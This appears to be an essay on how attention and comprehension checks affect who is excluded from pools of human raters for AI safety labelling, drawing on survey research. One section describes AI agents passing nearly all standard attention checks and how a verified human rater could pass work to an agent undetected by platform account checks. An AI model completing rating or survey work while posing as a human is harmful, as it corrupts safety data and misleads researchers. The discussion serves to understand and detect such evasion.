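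Refusal may be the largest source of false failures. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) reports that most people passed an instructed-response item, but 61% of those who failed seem to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. The 61% may be too high, because the researchers asked people whether they had complied, and "I refused" is a more flattering answer than "I wasn't reading". Refusers are not all good raters either, since someone who resents the check may resent the whole job. Still, a person who read the instruction and rejected it was paying attention, which is what the item tests. In a second survey, more people passed when the researchers gave a clear reason for the check.

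Even people who fail a check through inattention were often partly attentive. Lundmark and colleagues could still detect 22 of the 66 experimental effects among people who had failed, so these people must have read enough of the material to react to it.

### Who is in the group that fails

Suppose 1,000 raters take a check, and 100 of them are careless. If 80% of the careless raters and 10% of the careful ones fail, the project will have 80 careless raters and 90 careful ones who failed, so only 47% of those who fail are careless. Excluding all 170 would remove more careful raters than careless ones, even though a careless rater is eight times as likely to fail.

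This is because careful raters outnumber careless ones nine to one. If only 2% of the pool were careless, 14% of the raters who failed the same check would be careless. If 30% of the pool were careless, 77% of those who failed would be careless.

With two checks, the project has a choice of rules. The table is based on the assumption that the checks are independent within each group, so failing the first doesn't change a careless rater's chance of failing the second, or a careful rater's.

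| Rule for exclusion | Careless raters excluded, of 100 | Careful raters excluded, of 900 | Careless share of those excluded | Careless share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a single check | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Fails both of two checks | 64 | 9 | 88% | 3.9% |
| Fails at least one of two checks | 96 | 171 | 36% | 0.5% |

Requiring two failures makes the exclusions much fairer, since 88% of those excluded are careless, but it catches only 64% of careless raters. Excluding people after any failure catches nearly all the careless raters but also excludes almost a fifth of the careful ones. All three rules leave a pool with a smaller share of careless raters than the original 10%, so a team that cares only about the average rater it keeps may be satisfied with any of them. Whether the team should be satisfied depends partly on which careful raters it loses, because some groups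 fail more often than others.

The 88% is probably too high, because whatever makes a careful rater fail one check often makes them fail the next. A rater using a small phone will still be using it ten minutes later, and one who refuses trick questions on principle will probably refuse again. Suppose half of the 90 careful raters who failed the first check have a lasting reason like these and would fail any similar check, while the rest made a one-time mistake. About 47 careful raters would then fail both checks instead of 9, and careless raters would make up about 57% of those excluded instead of 88%.

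Careless raters can also stay careless, which helps somewhat. If all 80 who failed the first check also failed the second, the rule would catch all of them, and the share would recover to about 63%. Using different kinds of check should help more, because a layout that hides a long instruction won't hide a short statement in a grid. Varying the checks won't help with people who object to being tested at all.

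In a real project, the staff know only that 17% of raters failed, not how the failures divide between careful and careless raters. A pool with 21% careless raters and a check that never fails a careful person would also produce a 17% failure rate, and every exclusion from that pool would be correct. To tell the two situations apart, the staff need other evidence about the people who failed, such as their answers on a second kind of check or their own explanations.

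### Careless people who pass

The worked example assumes that a check catches 80% of careless raters. Easy checks seem to catch far fewer. Geisen and Poole looked for other signs of trouble, such as claiming to know a vaccine maker that doesn't exist or writing nonsense in an open question. Of the 11 people who failed to identify a vegetable, 91% showed at least one such sign, so the check seemed to flag few careful people. But 16.4% of the 678 people who passed also showed one. The check therefore caught about 10 people with these signs and missed about 111, a detection rate of around 8%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the other signs can also flag careful people, such as the few who really do have the rare disease that the survey asked about.

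Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, published in 2020, covers 62,639 respondents from six sources. Pew classed people as bogus if they said they lived outside the country, gave several answers unrelated to the questions, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. Bogus respondents made up 7% of a crowdsourced sample, an average of 5% of three opt-in panels, and 1% of two panels that Pew describes as recruited by address.

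To pass the attention check, respondents had to choose "Silver", and 84% of the bogus respondents did. The speed check flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes, when the median was seven. It passed 87% of the bogus respondents, and 76% passed both checks. Together, the checks caught an average of 29% of bogus respondents in the panels but only 7% in the crowdsourced sample, where bogus respondents were most common.

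Changing the time cut-off doesn't solve the problem. With a cut-off of four minutes, Pew would have flagged nearly four times as many respondents overall but only about twice as many bogus ones. Rettig and Blom (2024) regard very fast answers as a good sign of inattention but note that researchers have struggled to find a workable cut-off.

In the crowdsourced sample, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else. Pew's researchers think many of them were trying hard to give acceptable answers. Other research suggests that some were struggling with English or working on several tasks at once. These people do read the attention check, because they must pass it to get paid. A safety rater who worked the same way could pass every check, tick "No" to every question about harm, and look more reliable than a careful rater who failed one check.

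In the worked example, a check with figures closer to Pew's would catch 16% of the 100 careless raters and fail 1% of the 900 careful ones, removing 16 careless raters and 9 careful ones. That would leave 84 careless raters among 975, so their share would fall only from 10% to 8.6%. Bogus respondents aren't quite the same as careless ones, since a person who lies about where they live may answer everything else with care. But for a project that relies on one easy check, the careless raters it keeps are probably a larger problem than the careful ones it removes.

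### AI respondents

AI models pass these checks more reliably than people do. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) reports that an AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It failed 0.2% of them, whereas 1.1% of Geisen and Poole's respondents failed to write "Purple". Filtering with such checks will therefore slightly raise the share of AI answers, because it removes a larger proportion of people than of AI respondents.

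Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute how much follows from this. They distinguish between people who use a chatbot for some answers, AI agents that complete a survey when a person gives them the link, and agents that join a survey panel and keep working there undetected without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. To operate on a platform by itself, they say, it would also need a believable account history and have to evade checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't test the central claims. They posted the reply themselves after *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected it in May 2026. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

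The distinction is a good one, but it should give only limited reassurance to people running a safety-rating project. A real rater with a verified identity and a long record can hand the work to an AI agent, which would need only the ability that Rothschild and colleagues accept Westwood has shown. The platform's account checks wouldn't catch this, because the account is genuine.

Prolific has since tested its own detection tool, as Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*. Five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each completed a survey 25 times, and 124 people also completed it. The tool flagged all 125 AI-completed surveys and none of the human ones. The researchers then applied it to responses from 13 companies. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of them, and about 16% of 400 responses from the other, Amazon's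 Mechanical Turk.

The tool wrongly flagged none of the 124 people it was tested on, but a tool that wrongly flags 2.4% of humans would do equally well about one time in twenty. The few responses flagged at the 12 companies could therefore all be false alarms, but the 16% flagged on Mechanical Turk are too many for that. Prolific funded the study. The participants had high approval ratings, so less reliable pools may contain more AI responses. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objected that outside researchers can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

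The flagged responses were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots that the team ran on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the study's lead author, concluded that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. An ordinary comprehension check has a reasonable chance of catching such a bot but very little chance of catching a current chatbot, whose answers are more likely to look suspiciously good.

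Gordon considers careless and dishonest people a bigger problem for online research than AI agents, and the survey figures support this for now. Rating jobs may be different, because a rater who faces twelve hours of hostile conversations has much more to gain from handing the work to an AI agent than someone filling out a ten-minute questionnaire. Gordon also told Retraction Watch that the field is changing too quickly to predict with confidence even a couple of months ahead.

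## Who is removed when people who fail checks are excluded?

A check changes the mix of people in a pool only if some groups pass it more often than others. The effect on a group's share depends on two pass rates:

share after exclusion = share before × (group's pass rate ÷ overall pass rate)

Suppose a rating project has 1,000 raters, 300 of them from ethnic minorities, and a check that 55% of the minority raters and 70% of the others pass. If the project excludes everyone who fails, it keeps 165 minority raters and 490 others. The minority share falls only from 30% to 25%, but the project loses 45% of its minority raters and has much less data on how they judge replies.

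The example is invented, but surveys have found gaps of this size. In 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that young, Black and male respondents were more likely to fail attention checks, and Alvarez and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2019. Some researchers cite the 2014 study as evidence that less educated people fail more often. Rettig and Blom read it as showing hardly any difference by education in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*.

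Other early results are just as mixed. Rettig and Blom list three studies that found men less attentive than women and three that found no difference. Younger people did worse in most of the reviewed studies, but not all. Nearly all this research used volunteers or narrow groups such as students, so the results may differ partly because the studies recruited different kinds of people.

### A random sample of Germans

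Rettig and Blom avoided that problem by testing 4,026 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits people at random from the general population. Halfway through a survey in November 2018, the researchers asked how respondents would vote in a referendum on leaving the European Union, but instructed them in the question's introduction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. Each person randomly received one of four introductions, ranging from 58 to 347 words. The overall pass rate was 61%, falling from 79% for the shortest introduction to 41% for the longest.

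Pass rates differed most by education. The published figures imply that about 52% of people in the lowest of four education levels passed, compared with 66% in the highest. About 57% of men and 65% of women passed, as did 54% of people under 29 and 64% of those aged 49 to 58.

These gaps remained when Rettig and Blom adjusted for other characteristics. The odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were 2.1 times as high for the most educated group as for the least educated. If someone in the least educated group had a 50% chance of passing, an otherwise similar person in the most educated group would have a 68% chance. Women's odds of passing were 1.4 times men's.

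The odds of passing were 1.5 times as high for people on smartphones as for those on computers or tablets, although researchers often worry about the quality of answers from phones. The odds were also 1.6 times as high for new panel members as for those who had belonged for four to six years, so a safety project can't assume that its most experienced raters read most carefully.

Rettig and Blom also tried a speed cut-off, which flagged anyone who spent less than 300 milliseconds per word on the page. The table shows each group's share of the whole sample and of the people each rule would keep. The last column covers the people who followed the hidden instruction but were too fast for the cut-off.

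| Group | Whole sample | Kept by hidden instruction | Kept by speed cut-off | Followed instruction, but too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest education level | 15.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.6% |
| Highest education level | 33.2% | 35.8% | 33.1% | 43.8% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Over 68 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 6.5% |

The speed cut-off leaves the mix of education levels almost unchanged, so it looks much fairer on education than the hidden instruction. This is partly because its mistakes cancel out, which means that comparing the mix of raters before and after exclusion would not reveal them. About 10% of the sample followed the instruction but read too fast for the cut-off, and these people were unusually well educated. Another 7% missed the instruction but took long enough to pass, and a quarter of them were in the lowest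 education group.

Excluding people who failed the hidden instruction would have removed 39% of the sample but changed most groups' shares of it by only two or three percentage points. Only about 320 of the 623 respondents with the lowest education level would have remained.

Excluding people can also make a sample less like the population. Anduiza and Galais Gonzàlez (2017), in *Answering without reading*, studied a Spanish online panel that ran from 2011 to 2015. They found that excluding people who failed instructional manipulation checks added bias to descriptive results, such as the share of people who hold an opinion.

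Excluding people who fail a check can make a sample less representative even if the people who fail are unusual themselves. Suppose 35% of a population have degrees, compared with 50% of the respondents who pass and 10% of those who fail. If 60% of respondents pass, the full sample contains 34% graduates, close to the population figure because the two groups differ from it in opposite directions. Dropping those who failed raises the share of graduates to 50%.

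In the Spanish panel, however, Anduiza and Galais Gonzàlez found that passing depended mostly on how hard the check was, how much people wanted to take the survey for its own sake, and whether they had failed before, and less on demographics.

### Does the kind of check explain the disagreement?

Making a check harder can change the mix of raters who remain, even if the groups' relative odds of passing stay the same. Suppose 90% of one group pass an easy check, and a second group has half their odds of passing, so 82% of it passes. On a harder check that only 50% of the first group pass, a second group with half their odds has a pass rate of 33%. If the groups start out equal in size, the second makes up 48% of the remaining raters if the easy check is used and 40% if the hard one is used.

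Rettig and Blom found no consistent evidence that longer introductions were especially difficult for any group, and few differences in the mix of people who passed each version. But only about 1,000 people saw each version, so a shift of two or three percentage points would have been hard to detect.

The type of check doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement very well. Gummer and colleagues used an instructed-response item, which few people failed. They found that younger and less educated people failed more often, but men and women did equally well. Mancosu and colleagues found a difference by education in 2019 but none by age or gender. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who introduced the IMC in 2009, also found no difference by age or gender, but their best-known result comes from university students, who are mostly about the same age.

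Some political scientists have tried a check that is closer to a rating task. Before an experiment, everyone reads the same short, news-style passage, called a mock vignette, and answers factual questions about it. In five American studies from 2019 and 2020, pass rates for individual questions ranged from 36% to 81%. Non-white respondents generally scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than white respondents. Older people tended to do better, although age made no significant difference in the one randomly recruited sample. Scores did not differ consistently by education, party, ideology or interest in politics.

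The lack of an education gap is surprising because the questions test comprehension, which Meisters and colleagues linked to education in 2020. Perhaps the passages were simple enough for most people who tried to read them to understand.

The mock vignette study described the demographic links as modest because the correlations were small. For race, they were no higher than 0.15 in the sample with the largest gaps. But in the example at the start of this section, the correlation between belonging to a minority and passing is also just under 0.15, and that project lost 45% of its minority raters. A correlation this small means that race only weakly predicts whether one person will pass, but it doesn't rule out a group losing many of its raters.

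For a safety project, the mock vignettes are probably the most relevant of these checks, because raters also have to read a passage and understand what happened in it. Judging by their results, a comprehension check could remove more non-white raters in the United States even if it doesn't change the balance of political views.

### Attention disorders, second languages and other countries

Surveys commonly record age and gender, but a check may also remove people with traits that nobody measured. Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023) call the result "shadow" bias in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*. They are particularly concerned about people with many symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people low in conscientiousness. Some of them may avoid long, repetitive studies, and others may take part but fail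 an attention check or fall below a minimum accuracy.

Siritzky and colleagues give the example of a 2015 experiment by Clark and colleagues on how people get better at searching for objects on a screen. Participants did nearly 2,000 trials in an hour-long session on each of five days. Of the 19 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded two for low accuracy and four for moving their eyes or muscles too much while electrodes recorded their brain activity. ADHD symptoms could have contributed to both problems. Siritzky and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks like this can closely resemble the tests clinicians use to help diagnose ADHD.

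But the experiment doesn't show that the six people had more ADHD symptoms than the others. Siritzky and colleagues also use real data to illustrate how attention checks can skew hidden traits in a sample. That makes their concern credible, but it doesn't show how often people with ADHD fail an ordinary instruction to select "Slightly disagree". The risk of excluding them is probably greater in a twelve-hour rating job, which is more like five days of visual search than a short questionnaire.

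When a rater with ADHD fails a check because their attention lapsed, the check has correctly detected inattention, unlike when a careful rater misunderstands a badly worded question. But if the project discards all the labels from the rater with ADHD, it also loses those they gave while concentrating.

There is even less evidence on people reading in a second language. Neither Rettig and Blom nor the mock-vignette researchers compared participants by first language. Second-language readers might miss or misunderstand an instruction buried in a long paragraph, but their slower reading would help them pass a speed cut-off. If so, the two rules would have opposite effects on them, as they did for some of the less educated Germans. This matters for rating projects because many raters who work in English did not grow up speaking it.

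Reported failure rates for IMCs also vary widely between countries, from 19% in a Canadian study to more than 50% in a Japanese one and more than 70% in research covering Spain, Mexico and Colombia. The participants and the exact checks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank countries by attentiveness. But applying a single exclusion rule across an international project could badly skew the rater pool. If the pool were half Canadian and half Mexican and these rates held, at least 73% of the raters left after exclusion would be Canadian.

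### People who misreport who they are

Comparisons between groups depend on people describing themselves accurately, and careless respondents may not. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey, 50 of them click at random, and 1% of the population belongs to a small minority. About 10 of the 950 careful respondents will say they belong to it, and so will about 25 of the 50 random clickers. A perfect check would remove 25 of the 35 apparent members, or 71%, and none of the careful ones. The minority would look extremely inattentive to an analyst.

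The same 50 people would make little difference to a question that splits the population in half, such as gender, because about 25 would end up in each group of 500. Misreporting is therefore mainly a problem for small groups, which are often the ones a project most wants to protect.

In the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans, respondents say whether they support each policy on a list, and some of the policies contradict each other. The list includes both always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and making it illegal in all circumstances. It also includes both increasing and decreasing the number of police by 10%. In 2020 and 2022, about one respondent in ten supported both policies in at least one contradictory pair, even though the polling company had already removed the fastest and most repetitive respondents.

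Those who contradicted themselves were younger on average and less likely to be white or have a degree, which looks like the pattern from attention checks. But 240 of the 839 people who identified as transgender in 2022 (29%) had contradicted themselves, about three times the rate in the whole sample. If genuine transgender respondents contradicted themselves at the ordinary rate of about 10%, at least a fifth of the 839 would have to be people who weren't transgender. This is only a rough estimate, because genuine transgender respondents might contradict themselves more often for other reasons, such as being younger.

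Their reported votes also suggest that some were not really members. Among voters in this group who never contradicted themselves, 18% said they had voted for Donald Trump in 2020. That rose to 34% among those who contradicted themselves once and 45% among those who did so on both pairs, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two candidates at random. Removing everyone who contradicted themselves widened Joe Biden's lead in the group from 59 to 69 points.

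Weighting can make the problem worse. In the 2020 survey, people who contradicted themselves on both pairs had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for those who never did. Surveys give extra weight to people from groups that are hard to recruit, so a careless person who appears to belong to one of these groups counts for more than a careful person who doesn't.

Some people may also have a reason to lie about who they are. Pew Research Center explains that anyone can join an opt-in panel and collect a small reward for each survey, which encourages people to take as many as possible without answering truthfully. In 2024, Pew reported that 12% of opt-in respondents who said they were under 30 also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else. Pew suggests that some people may claim these identities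 to get past screening questions and collect the reward.

False members can badly distort a group's apparent opinions. Pew's 2024 analysis also covers an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% of that age group agreed. A filter that removed the false members from the opt-in poll would seem to suppress an unpopular opinion among the young, even though most of the people expressing it may not have been young or may not have meant it.

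Education can be misreported too. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* examines an odd result, that people with postgraduate degrees seemed the most likely to agree with survey statements regardless of content. The researchers replicated the result on the same platform, but not in a larger sample from a better panel. They attribute the original result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and conclude that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem.

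False identities probably explain part of the high failure rate among people who claim to be young or Hispanic in opt-in surveys. But random recruitment should keep out most people who join panels just to collect rewards. False identities are therefore a poor explanation for the German results, because that panel recruited its members at random, and because men, women and people with little education are all large groups. They also don't explain the racial gap on mock vignettes well, since that gap was largest in the randomly recruited sample.

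Safety projects that pay for raters from particular backgrounds may be especially vulnerable to people who lie about theirs, since the right answers get them the work. A high failure rate in one of these groups could mean that the check is unfair to its members or that many of the raters aren't members. Asking the background questions again some weeks later would help show which is true, because people who invented their answers may not remember them.

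### Losing opinions within a group

Even if a filter leaves the demographic mix unchanged, it may remove some opinions more than others. Suppose 200 young raters judge a reply, and 100 call it safe and 100 unsafe. If 40% of those who said "safe" and 20% of those who said "unsafe" fail a check, 60 "safe" labels and 80 "unsafe" ones remain. The unsafe share among young raters rises from 50% to 57%. Giving young raters extra weight restores their share of the pool but doesn't change that 57%.

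If a filter removes many young raters, but those who remain hold the same range of opinions as those removed, weighting can correct the average, although it will be based on fewer people.

Excluding people who fail checks may skew the opinions that remain. In the Spanish climate survey that Rubio Juan and Revilla analysed, people who failed the check differed from the rest on five measures of attitudes, as well as in education and the size of the place where they lived. But some of the difference in attitudes may reflect the difference in education. Careless answers can also look like opinions, because someone who ticks the middle of every scale will appear to have moderate views on climate policy whatever they think.

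The mock-vignette studies are more reassuring, because neither party nor ideology consistently predicted who would pass. But they didn't test narrower opinions about the subject of each passage, which may matter more. Rettig and Blom raise this possibility about their own check, which appeared in a question about leaving the European Union. Some respondents may have had such firm views on membership that they saw no need to read the introduction, and they would have failed the check even if their vote reflected those views.

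Safety raters could do the same. A rater who thinks chatbots should never recommend doses may stop reading the toothache conversation at the first mention of tablets, label the reply unsafe, and then fail a question about how many tablets the man has taken. A rater who is open to such advice has to keep reading to judge whether the dose is right. A comprehension check would then remove more of the raters who object in principle, whatever their age, race or education.

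## Does excluding people who fail checks make survey answers more accurate?

If a comprehension check can remove raters because of what they think, it should at least make the remaining answers more accurate. Survey researchers test this in two main ways. They compare people's answers with outside records, such as a register of who voted, or they see whether the effects in experiments with well-established results grow stronger after excluding everyone who failed a check.

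Comparing answers with records is the most direct test of accuracy, but records cover only facts, not what someone thinks about immigration or whether a chatbot's reply struck them as unsafe. If excluding people makes reported birth years more accurate, it has probably removed some careless opinions too, but it may also have removed sincere ones. Researchers can study opinions without knowing anyone's true view by running experiments that compare groups who saw different material. However, if the effect grows after people are excluded, that shows only that the remaining people reacted more to the material. Their average opinion may be further from the population's than the full sample's was.

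### Answers checked against voting records

*Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior* (Li, 2022) reports a test that Li ran with R. Michael Alvarez in Orange County, California. Just after the November 2018 election, they emailed a survey to the 531,777 registered voters whose email addresses the county held, and 6,952 completed it. Each email had its own survey link, so the researchers could match nearly every response to an official record of whether that person had voted in each of six elections, and whether by mail. The survey included an instructed-response item, which 15% failed, and an IMC, which 45% failed. People who failed could continue the survey, so their answers were available for comparison.

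| Share who gave a wrong answer about | Failed instructed item | Passed instructed item | Failed IMC | Passed IMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 6.3% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| City of residence | 8.4% | 6.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Voting in November 2018 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Voting in the June 2018 primary | 18.4% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 10.6% |

People who failed a check were less accurate on every question, but the great majority of their answers were still right.

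Some of the gap on voting may have little to do with carelessness, because most false reports came from non-voters who said they had voted, and non-voters were more common among those who failed. If every false report about the June primary came from a non-voter, 51% of the non-voters who failed the instructed item misreported, compared with 46% of those who passed. For the IMC, the figures are 55% and 39%, so more of that gap remains when only non-voters are compared.

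Excluding the people who failed did not improve the estimate of turnout. About 71% of all respondents had voted in the June primary, but the share who said they had was 9.4 percentage points higher. Judging from the published figures, people who passed the instructed item overstated their turnout by slightly less, about 8.7 points. But their actual turnout was 1.1 points higher than the whole sample's, so an estimate based on them alone was 9.8 points too high, slightly worse than using everyone.

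Voting by mail was different. People who passed and people who failed were about equally likely to have done it, so exclusion could remove wrong answers without making the sample less typical. For November 2018, the full sample understated the share of voters who voted by mail by 5.5 points. Excluding people who failed the instructed item reduced the error to 4.8 points, and excluding those who failed the IMC reduced it to 4.4. Exclusion improved the estimates for every election except the oldest, in 2012.

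These errors are bias, meaning that they would remain however many people took the survey. Exclusion also increases variance, because an estimate based on fewer people depends more on chance. A common way to combine the two is

root mean squared error = √(bias² + standard error²)

For voting by mail in November 2018, excluding people who failed the IMC raised the standard error from 0.6 to 0.8 points, which mattered little compared with the drop in bias. In a survey one hundredth the size, with about 70 people, the standard errors would be about 6 and 8 points. Exclusion would then raise the combined error from about 8.1 points to 9.1.

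The best way to handle people who fail a check therefore depends on the sample size and on whether passing is related to what the survey measures. Li and Alvarez point out that researchers often can't know whether the two are related, and they advise against dropping people who fail. People running safety projects usually have the same problem, since they rarely know in advance whether inattentive raters would find a reply more or less acceptable than attentive ones would.

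### Do experimental effects grow stronger?

Lundmark and colleagues' analysis of 66 experiments is a much larger test of exclusion. The average effect (a regression coefficient) was 0.05 for everyone, 0.06 for people who passed the checks and 0.02 for people who failed. Among those who failed, five effects were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

Excluding the people who failed removed 77,119 respondents, or 40% of the data. (The slides also give 77,089, but the total minus those who passed is 77,119.) The experiments' substantive conclusions did not change. Of the 66 effects, 57 were significant before exclusion and 57 after, with two gaining significance and two losing it. A sample 40% smaller has a standard error about 29% larger, other things being equal, while the average effect grew by only about 20%. On these rounded figures, exclusion may have made a typical effect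 slightly harder to detect.

The results depended heavily on the type of check. With a manipulation check, a factual question about the material people had just seen, the experiment's effect was 0.08 larger among those who passed than among those who failed. The difference was 0.04 for instructed-response items, which openly tell people which answer to choose, and zero for trap questions with a hidden instruction. When people were asked whether researchers should use their data, the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance.

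This suggests that a safety project would do better to ask raters about the conversation than to use a trap question, which hides an instruction in a paragraph. A question about who sent an invitation identifies people who missed something the experiment depended on, while a trap question mostly identifies people who skim long introductions. Trap questions can still be useful, since people who passed the one in Orange County gave more accurate answers about themselves. The experiments that used different types of check may also have differed in other ways.

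A more serious problem is that the checks came after the experimental material, which could have affected who passed. Choosing whom to keep based on something the material affected is called post-treatment selection, and it can make an effect appear when there is none.

Suppose a documentary about factory farming changes nobody's mind. Researchers show it to 1,000 people and show a cooking programme to another 1,000. In each group, 300 people already plan to eat less meat. In the documentary group, those 300 are more interested in the film, and 90% of them pass a question about it, compared with 60% of the other 700. After the researchers exclude everyone who failed, 270 of the remaining 690 people plan to eat less meat, or 39%. If everyone in the cooking group is equally likely to pass the question about their programme, that group's share stays at 30%. The documentary then appears to have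 raised the share of people who plan to eat less meat by 9 percentage points.

*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains that this kind of bias can arise in a randomised experiment when the outcome affects attention, or when a third factor affects both. The paper warns that many studies probably have such a factor. Safety labels can have the same bias if a rater's view of the reply affects how closely they read the rest.

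The mock vignettes described earlier avoid post-treatment selection because people answer the questions before the experiment begins. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* reports that people who did better on these questions showed stronger effects in several repeated experiments, so comprehension questions seem to identify people who take in what they read. But the questions outperformed other measures of attention only slightly, which suggests that some of the manipulation checks' large advantage may come from post-treatment selection or differences between experiments.

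### Testing opinions without a record

Reversing the order of the answers is another way to test opinion questions. If people read the options, the order should make little difference. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) applied this test to a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 Americans, taken just after the 2024 presidential election. The share who said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was 43% when that option came first and 34% when it came second. This 9-point gap would appear if 9% of people always chose the first option and the order made no difference to anyone else.

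Mercer compared three ways of screening people out. The first used questions whose true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second was a commercial service that tests people before a survey starts. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter file.

| Screening method | Share removed | Average order effect on 13 questions | Estimated presidential vote |
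|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 3 points | Harris ahead by 3 |
| Prescreening service | 48% | 4 points | Harris ahead by 6 |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 9 points | Harris ahead by 7 |

The trap questions reduced the order effect the most and removed the fewest people. Unlike the IMCs in other studies, they had no hidden instruction for a careful person to miss. Matching to the voter file removed the most people and made the answers worse. About half the respondents had declined to give the name and address needed for matching, and they were more careful than those who agreed.

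All three methods made the vote estimate less accurate, since Donald Trump won by about 2 points. Mercer concludes that the sample had too many genuine Harris supporters, and that false reports of voting for Trump had hidden this. People who gave irrelevant or nonsensical written answers favoured Trump by 29 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points, so many of them may name whoever won. Removing such respondents made the remaining answers more truthful, but it also removed an error that had been offsetting the surplus of Harris supporters. If an estimate gets worse after exclusion, that is therefore weak evidence that the filter removed the wrong people.

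A safety project could run the order test by showing "Yes" first to half its raters and "No" first to the rest. A large gap between the two groups' labels would show that position was influencing them, and the project could then check whether a proposed filter reduced the gap. The test would miss raters who misread the conversation and raters who click at random, because random clickers choose each option equally often in either order.

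Researchers can also measure the same opinion twice. Li's thesis includes a study with three co-authors in which Californians said how many groups on a list they supported, without saying which. A random half saw the same list with one anti-immigration organisation added, so the difference between the two averages estimates the share who support that organisation. The researchers repeated this with a second list, this time adding the organisation for the other half. Among people who had passed all the attention checks, estimated support was 36% on the first list and 25% on the second. Among those who had failed, it was about zero on the first and 60% on the second.

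The two figures can't both be right, and the researchers think many of those who failed were just repeating the number they had given for the first list. Only about 400 people had failed, so chance could explain much of the swing, but it is still some evidence that their answers were partly noise. Without a test like this, it would be hard to tell whether they were. The same people also gave more moderate answers about policy, which could have come from carelessness or having no strong views. If they really were more moderate, excluding them would make public opinion look more polarised than it is.

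### How much does stricter exclusion gain?

A project that excludes people must also choose how strict to be. *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels* (Raynes and Marlar) describes a 2023 comparison by the polling company Gallup that included 6,178 people from six opt-in panels. The survey had 24 questions, such as whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, for which randomly recruited samples provided reliable benchmarks. Gallup also looked for 20 signs of carelessness, including failed attention checks, rushing and repeated identical answers.

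Raynes and Marlar then tried four exclusion rules. Excluding people with at least ten signs removed 1% of the sample, and excluding those with at least six removed 10%. A limit of two signs removed 44%, and excluding those with any one of seven key signs removed 46%. None of the rules changed average accuracy against the benchmarks much. The two strictest rules brought the results slightly closer to the benchmarks but removed almost half the sample.

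One likely reason for the small gains is that excluding careless people can fix only the errors caused by careless answers. The people who join opt-in panels also differ from the population in ways that weighting doesn't fully correct.

The people removed were somewhat more likely to describe themselves as young, less educated or Hispanic, but no group was consistently unreliable. Hispanic respondents' reported smoking rate was 14.6 points above the benchmark for Hispanic Americans, while non-Hispanic white respondents' rate was 3.9 points above theirs. For health coverage, however, the Hispanic figure was within 0.1 points of its benchmark and the white figure was 7.2 points too low. A project that judged a group's reliability from one question could easily be wrong.

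Raynes and Marlar recommend removing only the most flagrant cases, identified by more than one sign. After a 2025 survey of Gallup's randomly recruited panel, Raynes's *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* went further and advised against removing flagged people automatically. Various combinations of signs flagged only about 2% of that panel. Raynes suggests analysing the data with and without the flagged people, because removing them usually changes little and can add bias.

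### The case for excluding people on a minority's behalf

A few careless respondents may barely affect an overall result but badly distort the results for a small group. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026), the source of the contradictory answers on abortion and policing discussed earlier, found that about 2% of respondents contradicted themselves on both subjects and another 7% to 8% on one. Removing all of them and reweighting the rest barely changed estimates of the national vote, and it changed Trump's share among Hispanic respondents by less than two points. But it widened Biden's lead by ten points among respondents who identified as transgender.

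This happens largely because the group is small, so even a few people who click answers at random can make up a large share of its apparent members. Recruiting more people won't help, because the number of false members will grow along with the number of real ones.

A safety project could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose ten raters say they belong to a minority, but three of them lied to get the work and call every reply safe. If five of the seven real members find a reply unsafe, the project will record the group as evenly split, even though 71% of its real members object. Excluding the three would make the result match the real members' opinion, although it would look like a loss of diversity because the data would show the minority losing 30% of its raters.

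Ordinary quality control may not be enough to find these people, since the respondents who contradicted themselves had all passed the polling company's own checks. Researchers can use contradictory questions to identify some of the careless people who remain and still collect usable opinions from everyone else, without a trick that careful respondents might fall for or resent.

These checks still miss many careless people. Someone answering at random supports both policies in a pair one time in four, so two pairs catch that person 44% of the time. Someone who picks an answer at random for each subject and repeats it down the list has a 75% chance of being caught.

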